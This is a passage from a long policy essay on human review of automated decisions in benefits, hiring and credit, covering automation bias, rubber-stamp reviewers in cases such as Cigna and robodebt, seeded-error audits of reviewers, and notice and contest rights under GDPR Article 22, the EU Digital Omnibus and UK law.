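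Green objects even more strongly to the comfort such policies provide. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion to keep risk scores in check, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it cannot change any sentence, and raises all the court's original worries if it can. This is slightly unfair to the court, since a score could change the sentence in a close case without determining it in others. But the court's confidence that judges can limit a score's influence on them conflicts with the research on automation bias.

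Human oversight also gives the people in charge someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

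Green would make agencies produce evidence before they adopt a tool. An agency would first have to show that the tool is acceptable in principle and suits the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on software. In between, people should decide alone unless research shows that the tool helps them. The agency would run laboratory tests to see whether it does, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool, and keep monitoring the tool afterwards. It would publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology in this way.

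Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably goes too far as a general rule. He mentions the Allegheny study, in which staff overrode many errors, and later research, such as the 2026 experiment on Los Angeles debt cases, suggests that a well-designed display helps. But his claim is a sensible starting assumption, because the agency must then prove that its reviewers can do the job.

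A better objection is that Green doesn't put the same burden of proof on officials who work without software. If an agency's officers already take years to decide claims and often disagree with one another, delaying a tool until it is proven to help them also does harm. The agency should therefore also test its officers working without the tool, and compare all the options.

### Reviewers in name only

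The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Some concern the software, such as the belief that it will pass cases it cannot handle to a person. Others concern how people and software work together. Organisations assume that a recommendation does not influence the reviewer's judgment, that she has the authority and the practical means to override it, and that an explanation will help her spot mistakes. They also assume that she knows what to do, is in a fit state to do it and wants to protect the affected person.

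Several of these assumptions failed in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, its employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

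Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were qualified and had the power to approve claims, but they reportedly spent too little time on each one to read the medical file. Cigna's software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2023 that they had denied more than 300,000 requests over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process helped it pay routine claims faster.

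The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with high scores to officials to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the authority did not tell the officials why an application had scored highly. They could search the whole file without knowing what to look for, or assume that something must be wrong. They also couldn't discover when an applicant's nationality had raised the score, which was one of the most serious features of the childcare benefits scandal.

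Nevada has planned a more ambitious system for unemployment benefit appeals, in which Google software would read the hearing transcript and the documents, recommend a result and supply the analysis. A human referee would then review the recommendation and sign the ruling. According to press reports quoted in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025), the state hoped to cut the time spent on a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

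At 240 words a minute, a referee can read 1,200 words in five minutes, or roughly eight minutes of a transcribed hearing. A referee who conducted the hearing herself might need less time, because she has heard the evidence. The plan also makes it easier to agree than to disagree, because a referee who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees must revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Investigating disagreements is a good way to improve software, but it may give a busy referee a reason to avoid disagreeing.

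A mistake may be hard to undo, even on appeal. Experts quoted in the reports warned that a court hearing a further appeal can't replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. If the software's output includes a made-up fact and the referee misses it, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected.

### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that it is making automated decisions. To rebut that presumption, the organisation would need to show that its reviewers work under conditions that let them decide for themselves. An agency can measure six of these conditions.

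A competent reviewer can decide the case without the software. The agency can check this by repeating the earlier test on past cases with the software's output hidden. If there is no type of case on which she does better than the software, she is unlikely to catch its errors. In the pooled experiments described earlier, adding people helped on average only where they were better at the task than the AI. Training should include examples of the system failing. The EDPS cites research in which seeing such failures reduced automation bias, though Green notes that no training has eliminated it.

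To check whether reviewers spend enough time on each case, the agency can estimate how long it takes to read the documents that matter, then count the reviews that took less. An average is not enough, since a few long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. That is a reason to avoid rushing reviewers, but it doesn't prove that giving a benefits officer ten minutes instead of five will make her more accurate. The agency can test this by giving a random half of its reviewers more time.

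*Evidence beyond the score.* Logs show whether the reviewer opened the original documents, and her written reasons show whether she used a fact not in the software's output. Allegheny's staff could compensate for faulty scores because they had information from the call and the county's records. Australian law sometimes requires decision-makers to examine the evidence themselves. In *Tickner v Chapman*, judges held that a minister who had to "consider" people's submissions could not rely on somebody else's summary. Pasquale would extend this to summaries written by AI, although he accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page file.

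An explanation from the software does not replace evidence. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Other research has found that explanations can reduce automation bias, especially for difficult tasks. Explanations probably help more when the reviewer can check them. "High risk because of irregular income" can sound plausible even when it is wrong, but a quoted payslip with a page number lets the reviewer check it.

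*Authority to change the result.* The agency should count how many overrides took effect, and compare the steps and minutes needed to override with those needed to agree. If a supervisor reverses most overrides, the supervisor is the real reviewer. A reviewer without authority cannot correct the errors she notices. Authority does not improve anyone's judgment, though, and Green is right that many officials already have it and use it badly.

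*Protection from penalty.* Staff in Australia's robodebt scheme were supposed to check its debt notices. According to the EDPS, managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees sent them out without a proper review. An agency can look for such pressure by surveying staff anonymously and by checking whether those who override the system more often get worse appraisals, miss their targets or face more questions than equally accurate colleagues. If only overrides need written reasons, reviewers will tend to agree with the system, so the agency should also require a short reason for agreeing.

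The evidence for protecting reviewers from punishment is mostly indirect. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first, even when nobody had stated them. Protecting them from punishment would not be enough if the organisation still rewarded the wrong result.

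One remedy is for the reviewer to decide the case and record her answer before she sees the software's output. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, considers this one promising because experiments have found that people work better with algorithms when they must commit to an answer first. Comparing her answers before and after she sees the output also helps reveal automation bias. Suppose a reviewer's first answer differs from the software's in 100 cases and she changes her mind in 70. If senior officers find that 60 of the changes corrected a wrong answer and 10 made a correct answer wrong, the output helped her overall, but automation bias may have led to the wrong decision for 10 people.

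This method takes longer, since she has to work through each case before she gets any help. She may also start guessing if she knows the software's answer is coming. The agency can check for this by comparing her first answers with her answers in cases where no software answer follows. If time is short, it should use the method where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What the law counts as human involvement

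California has one of the more exact legal definitions. By 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare must give people notice and usually a way to opt out. The duties apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. The law firm Taft explains in *Reminder* (2026) that a decision counts as human only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

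- she knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- she has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial may know how to read the output and have the authority to reject it, but she can't have analysed anything else. The definition therefore catches more than a rule that merely asks whether a human took part. (California might not apply it to a case like Cigna's, because the regulator removed insurance from its list of significant decisions.)

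The definition also gives businesses a way to avoid the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says that an earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitate[d]" human decisions. After businesses and others commented, the agency narrowed this to technology used without human involvement. It also removed language from the risk assessment rules about evaluating the need for human involvement. A business with a qualifying reviewer is now exempt from the duties altogether, so it has a strong incentive to say that it has one. The three conditions don't set a minimum review time, protect reviewers from penalties or require a business to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

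New UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. They cover significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. It consulted until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version that summer.

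The legal publisher Chambers says employers must ensure that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Reviewing a rejected job application after a complaint does not make the original rejection a human decision. Many employers seem not to meet this standard. A&O Shearman reports that the ICO contacted more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it alone, without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also mentions inconsistent practice.

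Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment reported by The National Law Review in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

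Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The article doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so having someone watch the system as a whole may be enough. California's test focuses more on the individual decision. Green examined the policies of his time, including the first draft of the AI Act, and found none that required a test of how well people and the software worked together before an agency started using it. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers actually decide will have to run that test itself.

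### Seeding 200 known errors

Agencies can copy a method used in airports. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The screener has to respond, and learns at once whether she found or missed the threat. This keeps her alert and shows her employer how many threats she would miss.

The invented agency from earlier uses software that refuses 10,000 claims a year. Officers review every refusal, and a blind audit has shown that 15% of the software's refusals are wrong. The agency collects 200 old files that the software wrongly refused. It also collects 200 that the software rightly refused, because otherwise an officer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. Senior officers confirm the right answers. The agency changes names and other details that staff might recognise, then adds about eight of the files a week to the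 normal queue for a year.

Officers know that some files are tests but not which ones. A colleague intercepts the test results before any letter goes out, and each officer learns afterwards whether she was right. The test files add 4% to the workload.

The results also predict how often officers should override real refusals. If they catch half the errors and overturn 4% of the correct refusals, they should override about 10.9% of real refusals (15% × 50% + 85% × 4%). The table gives five possible results.

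| Errors caught (of 200) | Correct refusals overturned (of 200) | Expected override rate | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4 | 15.2% | Officers find most errors and rarely add any |
| 100 | 8 | 10.9% | Officers help, but miss half the errors |
| 30 | 30 | 15.0% | Officers can't tell right outputs from wrong ones |
| 150 | 80 | 45.3% | Officers distrust the software too much |
| 6 | 2 | 1.3% | Officers approve almost everything |

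The override rate alone can be badly misleading. Officers who catch 180 errors and officers who choose at random both override about 15% of refusals, which is also the software's true error rate. An auditor who compared only the override rate with the error rate would think both groups were doing excellent work.

A very low override rate is more informative. If 15% of refusals are wrong and officers override only 1.3% of refusals, they catch at most about 9% of the errors, even if every override is correct. This calculation requires knowing the error rate. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. If the tool was wrong in 20% of cases, officers caught at most a quarter of its errors. If it was wrong in 2%, they overrode it more often than they needed to. Green reports that some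 official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. An agency that responded by setting a quota for overrides would encourage its officers to overturn good decisions.

Officers who overturn 80 correct refusals add about three errors for every one they correct. They may still be worth keeping if a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful grant, as the agency assumed earlier, but the agency would do better to find out why they distrust the software. Officers who catch only six errors offer claimants almost no protection, and the agency should treat its refusals as automated decisions until officers catch a larger share of the errors.

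Suppose the test predicts an override rate of 10.9%, but officers override only 3% of real refusals. Officers may have learned to recognise the test files, or the seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The software may also have improved. A new blind audit of real refusals can show whether it has. If 15% of them are still wrong, the test is overstating how many errors officers catch.

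The agency should also include several types of error. If it seeds 50 of each, officers might catch 100 in total, made up of 48 misread dates, 40 overlooked letters, ten rare conditions and two cases in which the software applied the wrong rule. Officers who follow the same wrong rule as the software will never catch that last type, as with Michigan's wage averaging.

The records of missed errors can show which of the six conditions is lacking. If most misses happened in reviews of under two minutes, officers probably need more time. If officers read the whole file slowly and still missed the error, they may need training, or the file may not contain the evidence. If an officer recorded the right answer before she saw the output and then approved the refusal anyway, the agency should ask her why. She may have trusted the software more than her own judgment, or she may have known that officers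 who override it are penalized.

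## Why a right to ask for a human depends on being told

A reviewer who is good at catching errors can help only the people whose cases reach her. An agency may send her every refusal, or only those that people ask it to review. If people have to ask, the safeguard depends on what they know as well as on her skill.

In 2019, Gavaghan and colleagues asked how anyone could demand human oversight without knowing that a system was making the decision. Their argument takes one sentence, but it has four steps:

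1. A right to human involvement does nothing until the affected person invokes it.
2. People invoke it only if they believe that it applies to them.
3. They usually cannot tell from the outside whether software made the decision.
4. Without notice, therefore, the right goes largely unused.

### Where the argument holds

The first step is true by definition, but the second has exceptions. A claimant whose back claim fails may appeal because she thinks the result is wrong, provided she knows she can. If every appeal goes to an officer, she then gets a human review without learning that software refused her claim.

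Knowing about the software matters more when the right to ask for a human covers only automated decisions, because a person then has to know that her decision was automated to use the right. It also helps her look for the likely kind of mistake. If she knows that software read her form, she might check whether it misread the date of her injury. Otherwise, she might imagine a sceptical officer and write a long letter about her honesty.

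Third, a refusal letter looks much the same whether a person or software made the decision, and some people never learn that there was a decision. A job applicant who hears nothing may assume that a recruiter preferred somebody else, even if software rejected the application.

Surveys suggest that few people would correctly guess whether a decision was automated. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed about 3,500 UK residents. About nine in ten had heard of facial recognition in policing, but fewer than one in five knew that AI could help assess who qualifies for welfare benefits. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about four in ten people in the EU had heard of their right to have a say when decisions are automated.

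These figures measure general awareness. Someone who knows that lenders use software may still not know whether it refused her own loan. People who have just lost a benefit, though, have more reason to find out than people answering a survey. The surveys make the third step plausible, but they do not measure how many affected people would have asked for a human if they had known software was used.

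### Duties that apply without a request

A duty to involve a human does not depend on people being told about the automation. If the law requires a person to decide every dismissal, the employer must involve one even if the worker does not know that software is used.

California's SB 947 takes this approach. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in early 2026 barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025, partly because he thought its notice requirements were too unfocused and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. A duty limited to discipline and dismissal partly avoids that objection, because it protects workers when a mistake would harm them most.

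Enforcing a duty may still depend on what the affected person knows. Suppose a delivery company lets software dismiss a driver and puts a manager's name on the letter. The company has broken the rule, but the driver has no reason to complain. An inspector could find the breach by comparing the dismissals with the manager's logs. But if the law relies on workers to bring claims, hiding the software also protects the company from enforcement.

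A duty to review every decision also costs more, because reviewers must read cases that nobody disputes. That is easier to justify for a few hundred dismissals than for millions of routine payments. Reviewers also introduce errors as well as correcting them, so reviewing everything can make decisions worse when the software is accurate. A right to ask for a human directs reviewers' time to people who think something has gone wrong, but it misses those who don't know to ask or can't.

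### Is Article 22 a prohibition or a right?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that are solely automated. Lawyers have disagreed about whether it prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. The difference matters because people need to know a decision was automated before they can object to that.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the bank needs one of the article's exceptions to use the software this way, whether or not the applicant objects. If the article only gives her a right to object, the bank may automate the decision until she does. An applicant who never hears about the software can't object to it, so only the first reading gives her any protection.

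The word "right" supports the second reading, as does the article's place in a chapter on individuals' rights. But one exception allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, which organisations would hardly need if they could automate freely until somebody objected. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the existing law as a general ban with listed exceptions.

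The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle and that the affected person does not have to invoke the prohibition. The court also held that SCHUFA's credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Notice matters here because a loan applicant deals with the bank and may know little about the agency that scored her.

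The case also shows why enforcing even a prohibition can depend on what people know. It began when a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. If nobody like her had asked, the court might not have ruled on the score.

When an exception to Article 22's prohibition applies, people must invoke their right to a human themselves. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A bank with a valid exception can therefore refuse thousands of loans without a human reading any of the applications, as long as a human intervenes when an applicant asks. Applicants can use these safeguards only if they are told that the decision is automated.

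### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed changes to several EU digital laws, including one to Article 22. The proposed text removed the language of a right and instead allowed a significant decision to be based solely on automated processing "only where" the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

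AK Europa saw this as a move away from the general ban. The new wording alone does not fully support that view, because "only where" would still make automated decisions outside the three exceptions unlawful, whether or not the person objected. The change to the contract exception was more important, because it would let an organisation call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

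Suppose an online lender receives 5,000 applications a week and could afford staff to read them. Under a strict necessity test, the lender would struggle to argue that the contract required automation. Under the Commission's version, it would not be barred from using software alone just because staff could do the work. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warned that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depended on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups.

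According to the explanatory text, an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This safeguard covers only the choice between automated methods, so it would not help the lender decide when to use a person.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, first rejected the change. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, left Article 22 as it was, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi welcomed the deletion of the proposed change and urged governments not to reopen the question.

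They reopened it within three months. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, restored the words "right not to be subject to" and moved the exceptions into the same paragraph. It kept human intervention and the chance to contest a decision as safeguards where the decision is based on a contract or consent. But it appears to have kept the Commission's looser test of necessity, because its explanatory text accepts automation even where a human could decide.

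The May draft would therefore give applicants a right that sounds familiar, but it would also let more companies rely on the contract exception. More people would then have to ask for a human after the decision, so it would matter more that they are told automation is used.

The draft partly reflects this. The Commission proposed to excuse organisations from some of their duties to inform people in simple, low-risk relationships, such as between a craftsman and a client. The May text does not extend this exemption to organisations that make automated decisions covered by Article 22. Its explanatory passage also excludes employment and dealings with public authorities. An employer could not avoid telling applicants about its software by claiming that they must already know.

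By late June, the country chairing the talks had presented five compromise texts, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), and the latest amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. National leaders had called for agreement on the package by the end of 2026. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

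That position is not law. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reported in late November that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Until the two institutions agree on a change, Article 22 still applies as it stands, and the Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition. An organisation that redesigned its process around the May draft would be relying on a rule that may never be adopted.

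### Britain's safeguards and New Zealand's court fines

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that permit automated decisions subject to safeguards, as described in the previous section. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

The act lists four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decisions it has taken, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the result. It must give the information without being asked, and the other three safeguards depend on it. Even an excellent appeal process is of little use to people who were never told that software made the decision.

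Under the older British rules, when a statute authorised a solely automated decision, the organisation had to tell the person in writing that it had made one. The person then had a month to ask for a new decision or a reconsideration. Such a deadline is fair only if the month starts when they are told about the automation.

The change makes notice more important because it replaces much of a ban with safeguards that protect people only if they use them. Under the old law, a British employer often needed an exception before it could reject applicants automatically. Now an applicant's main protection may be her chance to object, which she is unlikely to use if the rejection looks like a recruiter's decision.

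Under New Zealand's court-fines provisions, a person who owes a fine can ask for a human to review an automated payment arrangement, and she is notified that she can.

Court fines are an easy case for notice, because the court already has to send the person her payment terms and can mention the review in the same letter. She also knows whether she can afford the payments. A job applicant whom software ranks 600th may get no letter at all, and she can't judge her rank without knowing about the other applicants. Applying the same rule to recruitment may therefore take more than an extra sentence in a letter.

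### How many errors notice can put right

The invented agency from earlier sections decides 100,000 claims a year, and at a 10% error rate it gets 10,000 wrong. Suppose it reviews a decision only when the claimant asks. The number of wrong decisions it puts right is

wrong decisions × share told × share of those told who ask × share of errors that review corrects.

If the agency tells 10% of the 10,000 people it has wronged, 10% of those ask for a human, and reviewers correct half of the errors they see, the agency corrects 10,000 × 10% × 10% × 50% = 50 decisions. The table compares this with other possibilities, assuming that nobody asks without being told.

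| What the agency does | Wrong decisions reviewed | Put right |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Tells 10%, and 10% of those ask | 100 | 50 |
| Tells everyone, and 10% ask | 1,000 | 500 |
| Tells everyone, and 50% ask | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Reviews every decision without a request | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Telling everyone instead of a tenth of them takes only a sentence in a letter and raises the number of corrected decisions from 50 to 500, but 9,500 people still have the wrong decision. Reviewers missed the error in 500 of those cases, and nobody asked for a review in the other 9,000. Once everyone knows about the software, the agency will usually correct more decisions by making it easier to ask for a review than by improving its reviewers. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 1,000 decisions if 90% of people didn't ask.

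Reviewing every decision corrects the most errors but also introduces the most new ones. Reviewing only on request introduces fewer, because people who got what they wanted rarely ask for a review. Reviewing all refusals but no grants, as in the earlier example, is a compromise between the two.

In practice, a tenth may be a reasonable guess for the share of people who ask. Under Medicare Advantage in the United States, private insurers provide public health coverage, mainly to older people, and often require approval before they pay for treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, these insurers fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 11.5% of those denials, yet about 81% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

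This works out at roughly 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. Insurers must send a written notice explaining the denial and how to appeal, so most patients who didn't appeal had some notice. Some may not have understood the letter, some may have been too ill to deal with it, and others may have accepted a different treatment.

We can't conclude that 81% of the other denials were also wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor sends a document missing from the original request. But even if only a fifth of the remaining 3.6 million denials would have changed on appeal, more than 700,000 denials stood because no one appealed them.

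KFF counts denials whether software or staff made them, so its figures can't show how accurate insurers' software is. They do show that most people don't appeal a refusal, even when a review has a good chance of success. In Michigan, too, most of the people whose fraud findings the agency later reversed had never appealed.

### Robodebt

Under Australia's robodebt scheme, people could know about a decision without knowing how the agency had reached it. The scheme compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If a person did not say what she had earned and when, the system could spread her annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

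Michigan made the same mistake with quarterly wages. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported no income.

The first letters told people that their reported income differed from tax records and asked them to check it online, but did not clearly explain how the department would use the average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the letters in 2017 and noted that early versions left out the dedicated helpline's number. Many people therefore knew the government thought they owed it money, but not that the figure depended on an assumption they could easily have disproved.

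The woman would have known exactly what was wrong if the department had told her, "We have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight." A notice saying only that the department used an automated system would not have helped much. Even with that explanation, she would have needed payslips. These were sometimes from several years earlier, and some people could not get them.

Robodebt is also evidence against relying on individual challenges alone. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Those claimants won, but the scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt was not valid. By then the government had claimed more than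 A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments state on their websites that they use automation and explain in plain language how it works. It also recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

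These proposals complement one another. A clear path to review would have helped the woman whose income was averaged, and published rules could have let a lawyer spot the error before the woman received her letter. An auditor could have asked why the department kept using a method that a tribunal had rejected. On its own, a website notice is the weakest proposal, because someone who doesn't suspect that software calculated her debt has little reason to look for the notice.

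### The Home Office's hidden recommendations

People may have even less chance to object when software only advises an official. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should act on and how. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and published its findings in 2024.

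According to Privacy International, the Home Office did not specifically tell people that it was using the IPIC tool on their cases. Officials had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office replied that the tool helps staff prioritise work and that an official reviews every recommendation.

That reply may be correct, and the published documents do not show how often officials accept bad recommendations. But the arrangement gives officials a reason to agree, one of the warning signs described in the previous section. A migrant could not argue that an official had merely approved the software's recommendation without knowing that there was one.

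IPIC therefore exposes a weakness in rights that apply only to solely automated decisions. If a department believes that its officials really decide, it will conclude that the right doesn't apply and that it needn't mention the tool. The affected person can't test that belief because she doesn't know about the tool. If a right to know also covered decision support, she could ask what the official did with the recommendation.

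In this case a campaign group found out what individual migrants could not. But the group needed persistence and legal knowledge to do so, and it was too late for people whose cases officials had already decided.

### Can individuals police these systems?

Even people who know about the software may lack the means to challenge its decisions. Someone who has just lost her income has to find documents, meet a deadline and write a convincing account, perhaps in a second language. If only confident people ask for reviews, telling people about the software may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

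This is a good reason to make asking easier, but not to stop telling people that automation is used. The agency can let claimants ask by phone or through an adviser or union, accept requests that give no reasons, and keep paying a benefit during the review. When the loss would be severe and few people ask, it should review the decision without waiting for a request.

People's inability to see beyond their own cases is harder to overcome. If software ranks a woman below equally qualified men, she sees only her own rejection. She would need data about hundreds of other applicants to see the pattern, and she wouldn't get it from being told that software was used or from an explanation of her own result.

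People may also lack a real choice. A tenant may consent to automated screening because every landlord in town uses it, or a borrower may find that the "manual" application takes eight weeks when the automated one takes five minutes. Telling them about the software lets the organisation claim that they agreed, but does not give them a realistic way to refuse. An organisation that relies on consent should offer a human alternative that costs the same and takes only as long as the work requires.

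A review after the decision is less vulnerable to this problem. The applicant can go through the automated screening like everyone else and still have a person reconsider her rejection. But the flat may be rented to someone else by then, so the landlord would have to hold it briefly or complete the review before choosing a tenant.

### A right to contest and a regulator

In response to these problems, the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on checking whole systems in advance, and they would add this right to those checks. They model it on due process, the principle that people should have notice and a fair hearing before the state takes something important from them.

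Asking for a human is different from contesting a decision. An agency can satisfy a request for a human by having an officer look at the file and confirm the result. When a claimant contests a refusal, the agency has to address her objection. If she says the software used the wrong injury date, the agency must find out whether she is right, and it may not matter much whether an officer or a better program checks.

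Kaminski and Urban also distinguish between ways of designing the right to contest. The law can set precise rules or a broad standard, and it can prescribe only a procedure or also give people substantive rights against which to judge the decision. The GDPR's right to contest is a fairly broad standard, since Article 22 gives little detail on how an organisation must handle a challenge.

American credit card law is an example of more precise rules. A customer generally has 60 days to dispute a billing error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles. It can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, so it bears some of the cost of delay. A customer can use these rules without a lawyer.

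Similar rules would suit benefit claims, where an agency makes thousands of comparable decisions and the facts are often easy to check. They would suit parole less well, because a board may need months to gather evidence about a prisoner's release plan. Even the best procedure doesn't help people who don't know they can use it, so a right to contest a decision depends on notice, just as a right to a human does.

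Gavaghan and colleagues proposed an independent regulator that could write guidelines on good practice, keep a register of the algorithms that government uses, publish an annual report on them and monitor their effects. They wanted it to examine new uses of existing tools as well as new tools, because an agency can build software for one purpose and then use it for another.

A regulator can look for errors in cases that nobody contests. It could draw a random sample of refusals, as in the audits described earlier, and compare results between regions or ethnic groups. In Australia, a regulator with access to the tribunal's rulings might have forced the department to defend averaging in 2017. It would have needed the power to demand documents and enough staff to read them. Gavaghan and colleagues warned that strong powers require the capacity to enforce them.

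A regulator also can't replace an individual hearing. It may find that a system is right in 98% of cases without learning that a particular debtor has already paid. The right Kaminski and Urban propose would give that debtor a way to prove it, while the regulator can check whether the same mistake affects people who didn't object. The proposals are compatible, and Kaminski and Urban present theirs as an addition to the oversight of whole systems.

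The regulator also depends on being told, because it won't know what to inspect if agencies do not register their software. Agencies should also report how many people received notice, how many asked for a review or contested the result, and how many decisions changed. If a system refuses 50,000 people and only three ask for a review, the system may be excellent, but the regulator should check whether people read the notice.

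When a review finds an error that could affect other people, the agency should correct their cases without waiting for them to ask. If one claimant shows that the software misreads a certain version of a form, the agency can search for every refusal based on that version. If Australia's welfare department had done this after the tribunal rejected averaging, a few successful appeals could have protected hundreds of thousands of people who did not appeal.

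## Deciding who must be told, when and what

Whether anyone tells a claimant about the software depends first on how automated a decision must be before the law imposes duties on the organisation. If that threshold is high, an organisation can have a person sign each decision and conclude that it has nothing to disclose.

### Four triggers and one score

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications a year for warehouse jobs. An outside company's software scores each applicant and recommends rejecting or interviewing them. A hiring officer sees the score and makes the decision, following the recommendation 95% of the time.

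The GDPR's main duties apply to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, the word exempts the retailer, because an officer decides. The SCHUFA judgment partly closed this gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant in that case would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain because it had not refused the loan.

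The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The officer's overall agreement rate can be lower than her rate for rejections. Suppose the software recommends 1,600 rejections and 400 interviews, and she agrees with 1,584 of the rejections and 316 of the interviews. She has followed 95% of all recommendations but 99% of the rejections, so the software has practically decided the outcome for applicants with low scores. An organisation should therefore calculate the rate separately for each type of recommendation. Even these rates are not conclusive, because the judgment sets no percentage and an officer who reads every file carefully will often agree with good software.

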